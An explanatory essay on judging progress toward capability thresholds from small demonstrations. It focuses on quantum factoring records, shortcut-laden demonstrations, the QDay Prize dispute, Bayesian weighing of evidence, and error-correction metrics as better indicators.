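# Using early small-scale demonstrations to judge progress toward capability thresholds

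## What a small demonstration can tell a forecaster

Most new technologies work first on a scale too small to be useful. Governments, investors and engineers then have to judge from a small demonstration how far off a useful version is. The best-known such dispute concerns quantum computers, machines that calculate with the quantum states of objects such as atoms. In 2001 a group at IBM used one to factor 15 into 3 and 5. A quarter of a century later nobody has properly factored 21, and people draw opposite conclusions from that.

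RSA, a common way of protecting data on the internet, is safe only while nobody can factor numbers hundreds of digits long. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a procedure that a large enough quantum computer could use to factor them. In *Cryptopocalypse*, the computer scientist Ben Recht (2026) points out that RSA is still in use 32 years after Shor's discovery, and that a group claiming to have factored 21 in 2026 had built its circuit knowing the factors. Recht sees nothing to be frightened of. In *Why haven't quantum computers factored 21 yet?*, the quantum-computing researcher Craig Gidney (2025) accepts nearly the same record but denies that it proves a lack of progress, and he argues that factoring is not yet a good benchmark.

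The two sides agree on most of the facts but disagree about what those facts are evidence of, which is common in forecasting. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, reports that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AI will match humans at most economically valuable work.

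### Terms

A *small-scale demonstration* is a successful run of a method on a problem far smaller or easier than the ones that matter. An example is factoring 15, a four-bit number, with a method that could break RSA encryption if it worked on keys of at least 1,024 bits. A *capability threshold* is the level of performance at which a technology can do something that matters, such as reading other people's encrypted messages.

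Some demonstrations use a *trivial instance*, a problem so easy that it can be solved without the ability the demonstration is meant to show. Gidney illustrated this with an April Fools paper about factoring every number up to 255 with a quantum computer. The procedure worked just as quickly when a random number generator replaced the quantum computer. *Replication of Quantum Factorisation Records with an 8-bit Home Computer, an Abacus* (Gutmann and Neuhaus, 2025) matched the published records with a home computer from 1981. It also matched the factorisations of 15 and 21 with a dog that barked three times, since 3 is a factor of both numbers.

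Factoring 21 is a small task, but whether it is trivial depends on what the judge scores. If only the factors 3 and 7 count, a machine can get them by luck. If the machine has to carry out every step of the calculation, factoring 21 was still too hard for the quantum computers of 2025. A demonstration can also be uninformative because its designers built the answer into it. *Pre-compiled* circuits for Shor's algorithm have this fault. They rely on prior information that, according to *Demonstration of a Logical Architecture Uniting Motion and In-Place Entanglement* (2025), amounts to knowing the answer in advance, so they cannot scale.

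A *milestone count* measures progress by the named feats engineers have achieved, or by the largest instance of a problem they have solved so far. Someone who says of quantum factoring, "Still 15 after all these years," is using a milestone count. A *progress indicator* is any quantity that forecasters can measure now and use to estimate how far away a threshold is. The largest number factored and the hardware's error rate are both candidates, and they can suggest very different amounts of progress over the same decade.

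### Thresholds set by nature, by cost and by policy

How much a demonstration reveals depends partly on the kind of threshold the technology has to cross. Some thresholds are fixed by nature. A nuclear chain reaction either sustains itself or dies out, and neither funding nor a committee's decision can change the conditions it needs to sustain itself. A project close to such a threshold may still have nothing to demonstrate, because a reaction that nearly sustains itself still dies out.

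Other thresholds depend on cost, because the feat is already possible and the open question is when somebody will find it worth paying for. The security researcher Peter Gutmann gives an example from ordinary computing in *Why Quantum Cryptanalysis is Bollocks*. Factoring a 1,024-bit RSA key would take about a year on a supercomputer of the class that American national laboratories own. Gutmann has informally asked around for any known key of that size that would justify the effort, and nobody has named one. A demonstration on a smaller key is quite informative here, since the method already works and the remaining obstacle is cost. But the cost has to fall further for some attackers than for others. An intelligence agency with one valuable target will find the attack worthwhile long before a criminal who needs thousands of low-value ones.

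A technology can face both physical and economic obstacles. Gutmann cites a German government estimate that a quantum computer able to break 2,048-bit RSA would need 100 days and €4 million of electricity for each key. On those figures, most encrypted traffic would be too expensive to read even if engineers overcame every physical obstacle.

A policy threshold is a level of capability that a company or government has chosen to trigger a response. Sarma and colleagues recommend that officials adopt concrete triggers of this sort for revising their plans, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, or AI substantially automating more than 50 per cent of AI research. Nothing in the world need change at exactly 50 per cent, and the people who set the threshold can move it. Whether a system has crossed it depends on how the threshold is worded, who measures it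 and how they count. A demonstration is evidence about a policy threshold only to the extent that it tests the ability the policy names, which may be narrower or broader than the one that worries people.

### Weighing a demonstration as evidence

Suppose a forecaster gives a capability a 30 per cent chance of arriving within ten years. Call that "near", and anything later, or never, "far". Then a laboratory announces a small-scale demonstration. To know how far to move, the forecaster needs the *likelihood ratio*: how much more probable the observation is if the capability is near than if it is far. Bayes' rule gives the new probability, where *p* is the starting probability, *a* the chance of the observation if the capability is near and *b* its chance if the capability is far:

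$$P(\text{near} \mid \text{observation}) = \frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b}$$

It is easier to see with whole numbers. Imagine 1,000 technologies in this position, 300 of them near and 700 far.

The first case is a demonstration so easy to stage that it would appear with probability 0.9 whether the technology is near or far. Of the 300 near technologies, 270 produce it, as do 630 of the 700 far ones. Near technologies therefore make up 270 of the 900 with a demonstration, or 30 per cent. This is the same as their share of all 1,000, so the forecaster has learned nothing from the demonstration.

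A harder demonstration might have a probability of 0.6 if the capability is near and 0.2 if it is far, a likelihood ratio of 3. Out of 300 near technologies and 700 far ones, 180 near and 140 far would produce it. Seeing the demonstration would therefore raise the estimate that the capability is near from 30 per cent to about 56 per cent (180 out of 320).

The absence of a milestone is also evidence. Suppose a hoped-for milestone has not arrived, which has probability 0.8 if the capability is near and 0.95 if it is far. If 300 of 1,000 technologies are near, then 240 near ones and 665 far ones would lack the milestone, so the estimated probability that the capability is near drops from 30 per cent to about 27. The drop is small because most near technologies would lack the milestone too.

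It would be a mistake to apply that small reduction again every year, because the years are usually not independent tests. Ten applications would lower the estimate to about 7 per cent, which would be right only if they were independent. If the milestone depends on one missing component, ten years without the milestone have a single cause, and the later years add little evidence beyond the first.

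The dispute over quantum factoring is about one of these numbers, the probability of a flat record if the capability is near. In *As expensive as a plane flight* (2025), on the cr.yp.to blog, the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein imagines someone in the 1950s plotting the altitude of every landing so far to predict a landing on the Moon. All the landings are on Earth, so the graph stays flat until the first Moon landing. Nobody could tell from the graph whether that landing was five years away or would never happen. Bernstein thinks the record of quantum factoring is flat for a similar reason, which puts the likelihood ratio close to 1.

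Gutmann's slides imply a much lower figure, because if code-breaking machines were near, some steady growth in the numbers factored should be visible by now. If the flat record has a probability of only 0.1 when the capability is near, and still 0.95 when it is far, the same 30 per cent falls to about 4. These figures are illustrations that neither writer uses, but they show that the disagreement is about how the technology would develop on its way to the threshold, which closer study of the factorings of 15 and 21 will not settle.

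### Two opposite errors

A small demonstration can show that a principle works while nearly all the difficulty still lies in the engineering, so it is a mistake to treat it as most of the progress needed. In *Cheating on Quantum Computing Benchmarks*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025) says we do not know whether the remaining problems in quantum computing are hard like landing a person on the Moon or hard like landing one on the Sun, though he doubts it is the Sun. An early demonstration is compatible with either. Gutmann is ruder about people who take comfort in incremental improvements, pointing out that historians have made them for nearly 2,000 years on the question of what became of Rome's Ninth Legion and still do not know. In the worked example, a forecaster who makes this mistake looks only at the 180 near technologies with a demonstration and forgets the 140 far ones.

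The opposite error is to treat the small size of a demonstration as a measure of how much progress remains. A commenter on quantum-computing theorist Scott Aaronson's 2026 blog post *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* wittily did this. Assuming that machines had factored 16, 18 and 20 along the way, the commenter estimated about five years for each new composite number, predicted that 100 would be factored in about 2426, and offered to bet ten dollars that it would happen later.

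In *Before we start on quantum*, Aaronson compares such arguments to writing off the Manhattan Project in 1944 because it had not yet produced a tiny nuclear explosion, or the Apollo programme in 1967 because it had not carried anyone a tenth of the way to the Moon. These comparisons show that a flat record can come just before success, but not how often it does, because Aaronson chose projects known to have succeeded. Gutmann chooses opposite examples, observing that time travel and teleportation also have zero data points. Both lists are accurate, and together they make a fair case that a flat record alone is a very poor way to tell what is near from what is impossible. Aaronson partly concedes this, allowing that a field's claims are sometimes empty and that the only way to find out is to examine them.

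The same person can make both errors within minutes. Aaronson describes listeners who hear an explanation of quantum computing and conclude that it will change everything, then learn that it will not and decide the whole field is a scam.

### How difficulty grows

How fast difficulty rises between the small instance and the threshold determines which error is more dangerous. Suppose a method works at size 10 and the threshold is size 1,000. The table gives the extra resources needed under four invented rules for how difficulty grows with size.

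| How the resources needed grow with size | Resources at size 1,000, compared with size 10 |
|---|---|
| In proportion to size | 100 times |
| With the cube of size | 1,000,000 times |
| Doubling with each added unit of size | about 10²⁹⁸ times |
| 1,000,000 units to work at all, then 1,000 for each unit of size | about 2 times |

Under the doubling rule, a success at size 10 is almost no evidence that size 1,000 is coming, and anyone encouraged by it is making the first mistake. Under the last rule, a team that has assembled 900,000 units has no successes yet and would score zero on a milestone count, but it already has 45 per cent of the units that size 1,000 requires. A genuine success at size 10 is then alarming, because size 1,000 needs only about twice as many units. Bernstein expects roughly this pattern from quantum computers, with a long run of tiny factorisations, then a sudden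 jump to 1,024-bit keys, and 2,048-bit keys soon after.

A forecaster can seldom tell from past results which growth rule applies. In *Extrapolating quantum factoring*, the mathematician John D. Cook (2025) fitted several curves to the same two data points, the quantum factoring of 15 and, about ten years later, of 21. That is a gain of half a bit in a decade, and at that rate quantum computers would reach 1,024-bit keys in 20,000 years. If the number of bits doubles every decade instead, they would get there in about 100. A curve of the second type has three adjustable parameters, and there are only two data points, so Cook could also choose one that predicts RSA will be broken in ten years.

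To choose among such curves, a forecaster needs to know how the method works and calculate what resources the larger instance requires. Optimists and sceptics both need to justify their forecasts. An optimist should explain how resources will grow to meet the requirement. Aaronson asks quantum computing sceptics which step they expect to fail, and why, between today's machines, which have hundreds of physical qubits (the error-prone hardware units that hold quantum information), and a machine with a few thousand that corrects errors faster than they build up.

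## Why the size of the number factored does not track quantum computing

Most of the steps in quantum factoring are ordinary arithmetic, and the quantum computer performs only one step. How hard that step is depends on much more than the size of the number.

### Factoring 15 by hand

Shor's algorithm turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor a number N, you pick another number, the base, that shares no factor with N. Starting from 1, you then multiply by the base repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after dividing by N each time. The remainder eventually returns to 1 and the sequence repeats. The number of steps this takes is the *period*.

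For 15 with base 2, the remainders are 2, 4, 8, 1, and then 2, 4, 8, 1 again, so the period is 4. Half of 4 is 2, and 2 squared is 4. The numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, which are the factors of 15. This works because, for a base *a* with period *r*,

$$a^r - 1 = (a^{r/2} - 1)(a^{r/2} + 1)$$

is a multiple of N. The factors of N are usually split between the two brackets, and a quick method known since Euclid pulls them out. If the period is odd, or the second bracket is itself a multiple of N, the procedure starts again with another base.

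Ordinary computers can do all of this easily except find the period. For a number hundreds of digits long, the sequence is normally far too long to write out. A quantum computer can hold a huge range of exponents at once, compute the remainder for each, and make the results interfere so that the number it measures can be used to find the period. Under the recipe in *Pretending to factor large numbers on a quantum computer* (Smolin, Smith and Vargo, 2013), the exponents for 15 run from 0 to 255. A perfect machine using base 2 returns 0, 64, 128 or 192 with equal probability. Divided by 256, those are 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and the denominator of 1/4 and 3/4 is the period, 4.

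But with a number as small as 15, a wrong period usually still gives a factor. Suppose someone without a quantum computer guesses an even period between 2 and 14. A guess of 2 gives the brackets 1 and 3, and 3 is a factor. A guess of 6 gives 7 and 9, and 9 shares the factor 3 with 15. Of the seven possible guesses, only 8 fails. Lucky guesses like these are how the random number generator in Gidney's April Fools paper could match a quantum computer.

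### Why 21 costs about a hundred times more

The quantum step is mostly multiplication. The machine starts with a running product of 1 and multiplies it by a series of constants, applying each one only if a particular qubit is 1. The constants are the base, its square, its fourth power, its eighth power and so on, each reduced to its remainder after division by the number being factored. Factoring a four-bit number such as 15 takes eight of these conditional multiplications, and factoring a five-bit number such as 21 takes ten.

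Gidney compared the two lists. For 15 with base 2, the constants are 2, 4, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1. Six of the eight multiplications are by 1 and need no gates. The multiplication by 2 happens when the running total is still 1, so the machine only has to change a 1 into a 2 or leave it alone, which takes almost no gates. The remaining multiplication is by 4. Because 15 is one less than a power of two, multiplying by 4 and taking the remainder rotates the four bits by two places, which takes only two conditional swaps. For example, 7 (0111 in binary) becomes 13 (1101).

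For 21, the constants are 2, 4, 16, 4, 16, 4, 16, 4, 16, 4. None of them is 1, and multiplying by 4 or 16 no longer just rotates the bits. The best circuit Gidney knows for such a multiplication uses 41 Toffoli gates, which flip one qubit when two others are both 1. The first multiplication still needs almost no gates, but that now saves only one multiplication in ten, where before it saved one in two.

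| | Factoring 15 | Factoring 21 | Gidney's estimate of the extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplications by 1 | 6 of 8 | none of 10 | about 4 times |
| Share of the real multiplications that is nearly free | 1 of 2 | 1 of 10 | about 1.8 times |
| Work in each of the others | 2 conditional swaps | 41 Toffoli gates | about 20 times |

Gidney's circuit for factoring 21 has 2,405 entangling gates, the operations that link two qubits and account for most of the resources the circuit needs. That is about a hundred times as many as the circuit that factored 15 in 2001, which had about 20. Choosing another base for 15 makes no difference, because the fourth power of any number that shares no factor with 15 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 15.

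People whom Gidney asks to guess the increase tend to say 25 per cent, or perhaps double. Double would be a sensible guess for a typical number. According to Smolin and colleagues, the slowest step of Shor's algorithm takes time that grows with the cube of the number's length, so going from four bits to five multiplies that time by 1.95. The number 15 therefore takes unusually little work to factor for its size. At the cubic rate, another hundredfold increase in work would take a machine from five-bit numbers to about 23-bit numbers.

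The true gap in gate count between factoring 15 and factoring 21 is probably wider than a hundredfold. Gidney's colleagues ran intensive computer searches to shorten the circuit for 21, and he would expect a factor of 500 with only the optimisation that is plausible for large numbers. Running a hundred times more gates also requires error rates a hundred times lower. The most likely way to get those is error correction, which could multiply the number of qubits by a hundred. Gidney says he could therefore argue that factoring 21 takes ten thousand times the resources of factoring 15.

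The largest number factored is a poor measure of progress in quantum computing. A machine that could reliably run fifty times as many gates as the 2001 experiment needed to factor 15 would still have 15 as its record.

### Records that relied on knowing the answer

Published records nevertheless went far beyond 21. One way to factor larger numbers is to choose a base with a very short period, which greatly simplifies the multiplications. Smolin and colleagues found that every experimental factoring up to 2013 had done this to some degree. The 2001 experiment on 15 used base 7, with a period of 4, and base 11, with a period of 2. It ran on seven qubits, while the best general design needed eight. The 2012 experiment on 21 used base 4, with a period of 3, and needed only one qubit and one three-level unit.

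They then extended the trick to any product of two different odd primes, which always has a base with a period of 2. For 21, one such base is 8, because 8 times 8 is 64, one more than three times 21. The numbers on either side of 8 are 7 and 9, which share the factors 7 and 3 with 21. Anyone who knows the factors of a large number can calculate such a base quickly, but nobody knows how to do it quickly without them. With such a base, the quantum circuit needs only two qubits and a single gate between them, and its output is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

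Coin tosses can replace the two-qubit circuit when the circuit is prepared using factors that are already known. Smolin and colleagues tossed a quarter ten times to factor 15, a penny twenty times to factor the 768-bit number RSA-768, and another quarter to factor a 20,000-bit number. They concluded that a factoring demonstration should be judged by the length of the period found, and that the program preparing the circuit must not use knowledge of the answer. Gidney (2020) later ran the two-qubit circuit on real hardware as an April Fools joke, and reported the factors of a 6,021-digit number in *Factoring the largest number ever with a quantum computer*.

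The early experiments, which Smolin and colleagues call technology demonstrations, had some value because they showed that physicists could control a few qubits. When the team that factored 21 deliberately added noise, the pattern in their data faded, as it should if a quantum process had produced it. Gutmann and Neuhaus write that the papers on 15, 21 and 35 never claimed to set factoring records, and that the media made those claims afterwards.

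### Records that left the quantum computer almost nothing to do

Other record-setters did not need to know the factors. They used an ordinary computer to shrink the problem first. In 2012 Nanyang Xu and colleagues factored 143 with four qubits by writing out the long multiplication of two unknown binary numbers and treating each column as an equation. Simplifying the equations fixed most of the unknown bits. Four were left, bound by three short equations:

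$$p_1 + q_1 = 1, \qquad p_2 + q_2 = 1, \qquad p_2 q_1 + p_1 q_2 = 1$$

The quantum device solved these. So could anybody with a pencil, since four bits have only 16 possible settings.

Two years later Dattani and Bryans (2014), in *Quantum factorization of 56153 with only 4 qubits*, noticed that factoring 56,153 reduces to the same three equations. Its factors, 241 and 233, differ in two binary digits, as do 11 and 13, the factors of 143. The 2012 experiment had therefore already factored 56,153, though the experimenters did not know it. The record doubled in length, from 8 bits to 16, without a new experiment. Dattani and Bryans acknowledged that an ordinary computer can solve the equations trivially, and that the reduction will not crack a large RSA key unless the attacker knows in advance that its factors differ in only two bits.

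Gutmann and Neuhaus found the same trick in later factorizations of a seven-digit number and then a 54-digit one, both in 2018. In 2019, researchers factored 1,099,551,473,989 after ordinary computing had reduced it to a problem for three qubits. Gutmann and Neuhaus suggest a quick check for such specially chosen numbers: write them in binary. This one begins with a 1 and a long row of zeros.

The most alarming headline came from a 2024 paper in which Chao Wang and colleagues reported using a D-Wave annealer to factor a 2,048-bit RSA number, the size that protects real traffic. An annealer searches for the lowest-energy arrangement of its qubits and does not run Shor's algorithm. Gutmann and Neuhaus found that the two prime factors of each of the paper's ten numbers were only 2 or 6 apart. Software that makes real keys rejects primes this close together, because their product can be factored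 by hand. For example, the factors of 55 are 6 apart. Adding 9 to 55 gives 64, whose square root is 8, and subtracting and adding 3 gives the factors, 5 and 11.

Gutmann and Neuhaus wrote this method for their 1981 home computer, a VIC-20, and ran it on an exact emulation of the machine's processor. The program factored all ten numbers, and the original hardware would have needed about 16.5 seconds for each. They factored 15 and 21 by division on an abacus. Their dog factored 35, which a 2019 quantum experiment had failed to factor, by barking five times. For the 2,048-bit numbers, they proposed that a computer take the square root and the dog bark once or three times to show how far to step from it. Gutmann said in a comment on Schneier's blog that the paper was not an April Fools joke and that it had been very hard to write a serious-sounding paper on this subject.

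Experts disagree about what the record is. Gidney accepts 15. Physicists dispute whether the 2001 machine was properly quantum, and if it was not, he would credit a 2015 experiment with trapped ions instead. Dattani and Bryans wrote in 2014 that nobody had factored even 15 without using prior knowledge of the answer. Gutmann and Neuhaus count no demonstration as genuine factoring. Schneier, summarising their paper, gave the legitimate record as 35, although the paper lists 35 as a failure.

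### A shortcut that works only on small numbers

Small instances can also make a hopeless method look good. In March 2026 the Advanced Quantum Technologies Institute announced the JVG algorithm, which it said needed a thousandth of the quantum resources of Shor's algorithm. SecurityWeek (2026) reported that JVG upended projections of when encryption would be broken, and popular articles spoke of breaking 2,048-bit RSA with 5,000 qubits.

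The JVG algorithm moves the computationally demanding multiplications to an ordinary computer, which works out the remainder for every exponent and loads the whole list into the quantum machine. Aaronson explains in *The “JVG algorithm” is crap* that the length of this list grows exponentially. For 15, it has 256 entries. A reader commenting on a post by Schneier (2026) noted that the largest number tested in the JVG paper was 1,363, for which the list has about two million entries. A laptop can easily handle a list of that size, but the list for a 2,048-bit key would have about 10¹²³³ entries.

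Doing some of the work in advance can be legitimate. In a comment under Aaronson's post, Gidney described a technique that saves quantum gates by using tables of precomputed values, which must stay small because large ones would take too many resources. He had also noticed that the JVG paper fitted curves to results at tiny sizes, a practice he called common in bad factoring papers. Any curve fitted at those sizes will miss resource requirements that become prohibitive only at larger ones.

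### The QDay Prize

In 2025 Project Eleven, a company that sells tools for moving to quantum-resistant encryption, tried to clear up this confusion with an open contest. The target was elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin wallets. Each wallet has a private key, a secret number, and a public key calculated from it. Calculating the private key from the public key is impractical for ordinary computers when the keys are full size, but a variant of Shor's algorithm can do it by finding a period.

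The Quantum Insider's *Quantum Contest Offers 1 Bitcoin for Cracking Encryption With Shor’s Algorithm* (2025) describes a contest to break the largest key on a quantum computer by 5 April 2026. The prize was one bitcoin, then worth about $84,000. The organisers supplied practice keys of 1 to 25 bits, while a real Bitcoin wallet uses a 256-bit key. Entrants had to implement Shor's algorithm gate by gate and submit their code, with "No classical shortcuts. No hybrid tricks."

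Project Eleven invited Gidney to enter the QDay Prize in May 2025, and he declined. In *The predictable failure of the QDay Prize* (Gidney, 2026), he recalls two objections. The first was that real code-breaking will need error correction, which current machines could not supply on the scale required, so entrants would be running circuits with different resource requirements and problems. The second was that small keys are easy to break by accident. The organisers had promised to disqualify tricks like the one in his April Fools paper, but he warned them that the winner would probably be whoever best disguised the role of luck in their result.

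On 24 April 2026, Project Eleven (2026) gave the prize to Giancarlo Lelli, an independent researcher who had recovered a 15-bit key using a quantum computer available over the internet. The company called this the largest public demonstration of an attack that threatens more than $2.5 trillion in digital assets, and advertised it as a 512-fold advance on a 6-bit key broken seven months earlier.

The factor of 512 is the growth in the number of possible keys, which doubles with each of the nine extra bits. It correctly measures the effort of trying keys one by one, but Shor's algorithm is valuable because its work grows much more slowly. If that work grows with roughly the cube of the key's length, as in factoring, the step from 6 bits to 15 is about a sixteenfold advance, even assuming the quantum computer did the work.

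The quantum computer apparently had not helped Lelli recover the key. Yuval Adam, a programmer, replaced the quantum computer in Lelli's published code with Linux's built-in random number generator. Protos' *Project Eleven paid a quantum prize for a random number generator* reports that the program still recovered the key in a comparable number of attempts. Jonas Schnelli, a former maintainer of Bitcoin's core software, said he had reproduced the whole procedure in about 20 lines of code with no quantum hardware.

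The explanation is that an ordinary program turns the output of each quantum run into a candidate key and tests it against the public key, discarding it if it fails. With only 32,767 possible keys, 100,000 random candidates include the right one about 95 per cent of the time. Lelli had warned in the notes accompanying his code that when the runs greatly outnumber the possible keys, noise alone will probably find the answer. Adam's comparison cannot rule out a slight contribution from the quantum computer, but the entrant was responsible for showing that there was one.

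Lelli may not have meant to deceive anyone. Gidney read the code and thought the quantum circuit was correct, though oddly designed. The code produced the expected answer, and only a run that should have failed could have shown that the answer didn't come from the circuit.

The organisers defended the award by saying that three independent experts had judged the entries against criteria fixed in advance and that the winner had followed the rules. They added that the entry had demonstrated this class of attack on real, publicly available hardware when people kept claiming that quantum computers could not break 16 bits. Alex Pruden, the company's chief executive, called the entry incremental progress in a noisy, early field and complained that critics were changing the standard for success.

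Gidney replied that the rules were wrong if they allowed a winner whose quantum computer contributed nothing, and the organisers had known of the danger. He answered the claim of progress by saying that the same entry would have succeeded in 1996, when quantum computers barely existed. A result that would appear whatever the quality of the hardware has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is not evidence that the hardware has improved.

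By 26 April the organisers had accepted the criticism and were asking for better ideas. According to Yellow's *Quantum Test For Bitcoin Misleading?*, Pruden acknowledged that small problems are an imperfect measure. Gidney, who takes the threat to encryption seriously, feared that a prize meant to warn people about it had given sceptics another joke to make. Gutmann made one the same day, offering to produce the same result for "a tin of dog food and a thrown tennis ball" in *The quantum dog-and-abacus show continues* (Gutmann, 2026).

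### The case for demanding factors anyway

The sceptics still have a good argument that does not depend on any of the bad records. Governments and companies are replacing their encryption because quantum computers are supposed to factor large numbers, so the field should be able to demonstrate some factoring. Anyone can check the factors by multiplying them together. Gidney would rather people followed progress in error correction, but those measurements come from the laboratories that build the machines, and few outsiders can audit them. After so many bad records, outsiders have some reason to insist on a test they can check for themselves.

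The large number of gates needed to factor 21 does not fully answer the complaint, because it also shows how little the machines could do. Gidney puts the error rate of current hardware at around one per thousand gates. If errors are independent, a 20-gate circuit runs without error 98 per cent of the time, and a 2,405-gate circuit only about 9 per cent. Attacks on real keys need billions of gates. When Gutmann says that quantum computing is "not getting anywhere" (quoted in Bernstein, 2025), he is at least right that the machines are still very far from running circuits of that size.

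He is wrong about the progress, however. By Gidney's figures, gate errors fell from around 10 per cent in 1996 to around 0.1 per cent in 2026, while the honest factoring record went from nothing to 15. Sceptics are entitled to proof, but the largest number factored is too coarse a measure to show this hundredfold improvement in the hardware.

Gutmann and Neuhaus have proposed a fair test. An outsider multiplies two random primes of 64 or 128 bits and discards them, and the experimenters must recover the primes without first using an ordinary computer to convert the problem into a different one. They must do this for ten such numbers. The test would rule out every trick described above, and any laboratory that passed it would satisfy the sceptics. But it would be a poor measure of progress, because every machine that couldn't factor the smallest permitted number, which has 128 bits, would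 score zero. Even the most economical design that Smolin and colleagues cite needs 194 qubits that make essentially no errors to factor a number of that size.

### When the size will start to matter

The size of the number factored will become a useful measure of progress in quantum computing once error-corrected qubits carry out all the multiplications, nobody preparing the circuit knows the factors, and the number is too large to factor by random guessing.

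Machines were approaching the first of these conditions in late 2026. Perlin, He and colleagues (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Execution of Error-Corrected Quantum Algorithms*, ran two small algorithms, neither of them Shor's, on Quantinuum processors. The largest run used 12 logical qubits, each spread over several physical ones to protect it from errors, according to Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026). That is more than the ten qubits needed for an honest factoring of 21, but factoring 21 with Gidney's circuit would also take 2,405 operations between logical qubits. The run's 2,132 two-qubit gates were between physical qubits, and a single operation between logical qubits takes several of those.

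Once a machine can do that, the exceptional ease of factoring 15 no longer distorts the record, and the size of the number factored begins to track capability, as people have always assumed it did. Factoring a 32-bit number takes about 50 logical qubits, while a 2,048-bit key takes about 3,074 and some 260,000 times as much multiplication. A laboratory that went from 32 bits to 64 under those conditions would have raised its capacity about eightfold, whereas the step from 143 to 56,153 took no new capacity.

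## Measuring quantum computers by error rates and by what code-breaking requires

Until a machine can factor small numbers without shortcuts that depend on already knowing the answer, forecasters can track how reliable the hardware is and how much of it a code-breaking calculation would need. Engineers have improved the machines and theorists have reduced the requirement, so the gap between existing hardware and what code-breaking requires has been narrowing.

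### Why more qubits can mean fewer errors

Physical qubits fail far too often to run the billions of gates needed to break RSA, so engineers combine them into logical qubits, whose errors the machine can detect and correct as it runs.

An ordinary computer can protect a bit by storing several copies and taking a majority vote. This doesn't work for qubits, because nobody can copy a qubit in an unknown state, and measuring it destroys the state. Naru News' *What is a logical qubit* describes a method that uses extra qubits to check only whether neighbouring qubits still have the right relation to each other, which reveals nothing about the information they hold. An ordinary computer then works out from the failed checks where an error probably occurred. One pass over all the checks is called a *round*, and the machine repeats rounds until the calculation ends.

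The checks themselves need gates, which make errors of their own. Adding qubits therefore helps only if the hardware's error rate is below a *threshold*. For the surface code, a well-studied scheme in which qubits sit on a flat grid and interact only with their neighbours, the threshold is about 1 per cent. Sevilla and Riedel (2020), in *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing*, use this approximation for the error rate of a logical qubit:

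$$p_L \approx \sqrt{10}\,p_P\left(\frac{p_P}{p_{th}}\right)^{(d-1)/2}$$

Here *p_P* is the error rate of the physical gates and *p_th* is the threshold. The *distance*, *d*, is the smallest number of errors that can corrupt the logical qubit without making any check fail. In the assumed layout, a logical qubit of distance *d* takes (2*d* − 1)² physical qubits.

If gates fail once in 1,000 operations, a tenth of the threshold, each increase of 2 in the distance cuts the logical error rate tenfold. At distance 3, a logical qubit takes 25 physical qubits and fails about 3 times in 10,000. At distance 11, it takes 441 and fails about 3 times in 100 million, so about 18 times as many qubits cut the error rate by a factor of 10,000. If gates fail 2 per cent of the time, twice the threshold, each increase of 2 in the distance doubles the logical error rate. A laboratory that cuts its gate error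 rate from 5 per cent to 1.5 per cent has come much closer to a working machine, but it still gains nothing by adding qubits because 1.5 per cent is above the threshold.

### A decade of protected bits

*Quantum Error Correction goes FOOM* (Gidney, 2025) follows a series of experiments by one research group, first at the University of California, Santa Barbara and later at Google. The group stored a single ordinary bit on quantum hardware and measured its half-life. This is easier than storing a qubit because the only errors that matter are *bit flips*, which turn a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. A qubit can also suffer *phase flips*, which the code used in these experiments makes worse.

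| Year | Physical qubits | Half-life of the protected bit |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 9 | about 100 microseconds |
| 2021 | 21 | 3 milliseconds |
| 2023 | 51 | 300 milliseconds |
| 2024 | 59 | 2 hours |

Gidney explains the shape of this record with a simple model,

$$L = C\lambda^q$$

where *L* is the lifetime, *C* a constant, *λ* a measure of the qubits' quality and *q* their number. Suppose that *λ* stays at 2 while the number of qubits doubles every year, starting from one. The lifetime, in multiples of *C*, is then 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and, after five years, more than 4 billion. Anyone who looked only at the lifetime would see very little for years and then a sudden leap, although the hardware had grown at a steady rate throughout.

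The model doesn't account for the increase in lifetime from 2023 to 2024, which came with only eight more qubits. In 2023, cosmic rays and similar impacts occasionally disabled the whole chip, which limited the lifetime no matter how good the individual qubits were. The group redesigned the chip to resist them, and the half-life rose about 24,000-fold. Gidney thinks that without the impacts, the 2023 lifetime would already have been too long to measure. Another limit is *leakage*, in which a superconducting qubit drifts out of the two states that represent 0 and 1. Leaked qubits accumulate until they ruin the calculation. A power cut would also limit the lifetime if the laboratory had no generator.

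Gidney expects protected qubits to follow the same course. His rule for the surface code is that quadrupling the number of physical qubits will square the logical error rate. The best experiment of 2024 had a logical error rate of 0.1 per cent per round, which gave a half-life of about 300 microseconds. One quadrupling would bring the error rate to one in a million, and a second would bring it to one in a trillion, with a half-life of about three days. A third would extend the half-life to billions of years.

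Hardware of that quality would still make the leap, but it would need more qubits than Gidney's arithmetic implies. The 2024 experiment used 101 physical qubits, so quadrupling them would give about 400. But according to Aaronson, in *Quantum fault-tolerance milestones dropping like atoms*, Google projected that an error rate of one in a million would take about 1,500. Sevilla and Riedel's formula may explain the difference. Quadrupling the qubits doubles the distance, which roughly squares the term in brackets but leaves the factor in front unchanged. When the hardware is only just below the threshold, much of the low error rate comes from that factor.

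Gidney thinks qubit quality will stop being a barrier within five years. He lists the number of qubits and their speed as separate barriers.

### An index that combines number and quality

Sevilla and Riedel wanted a single number that would rise as machines approached code-breaking, even before any could support a logical qubit. A count of physical qubits was not enough, because a large machine with poor gates is useless. They also found signs that designers trade gate quality for size. Larger machines tended to have higher error rates, although the evidence was weak for superconducting machines alone.

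Their index, *generalized logical qubits*, divides the number of physical qubits, *N_P*, by the number that one excellent logical qubit would need at the machine's error rate:

$$N_L = N_P\left[4\,\frac{\log(\sqrt{10}\,p_P/p_L)}{\log(p_{th}/p_P)}+1\right]^{-2}$$

They set the acceptable logical error rate, *p_L*, at 10⁻¹⁸ and the threshold at 10⁻². For a physical error rate of 0.001, the logarithm in the numerator is 15.5 and the one in the denominator is 1. The expression in brackets is therefore 4 × 15.5 + 1 = 63, and its square is 3,969. A machine with 3,969 such qubits scores 1, and a machine with 100 scores about 0.025.

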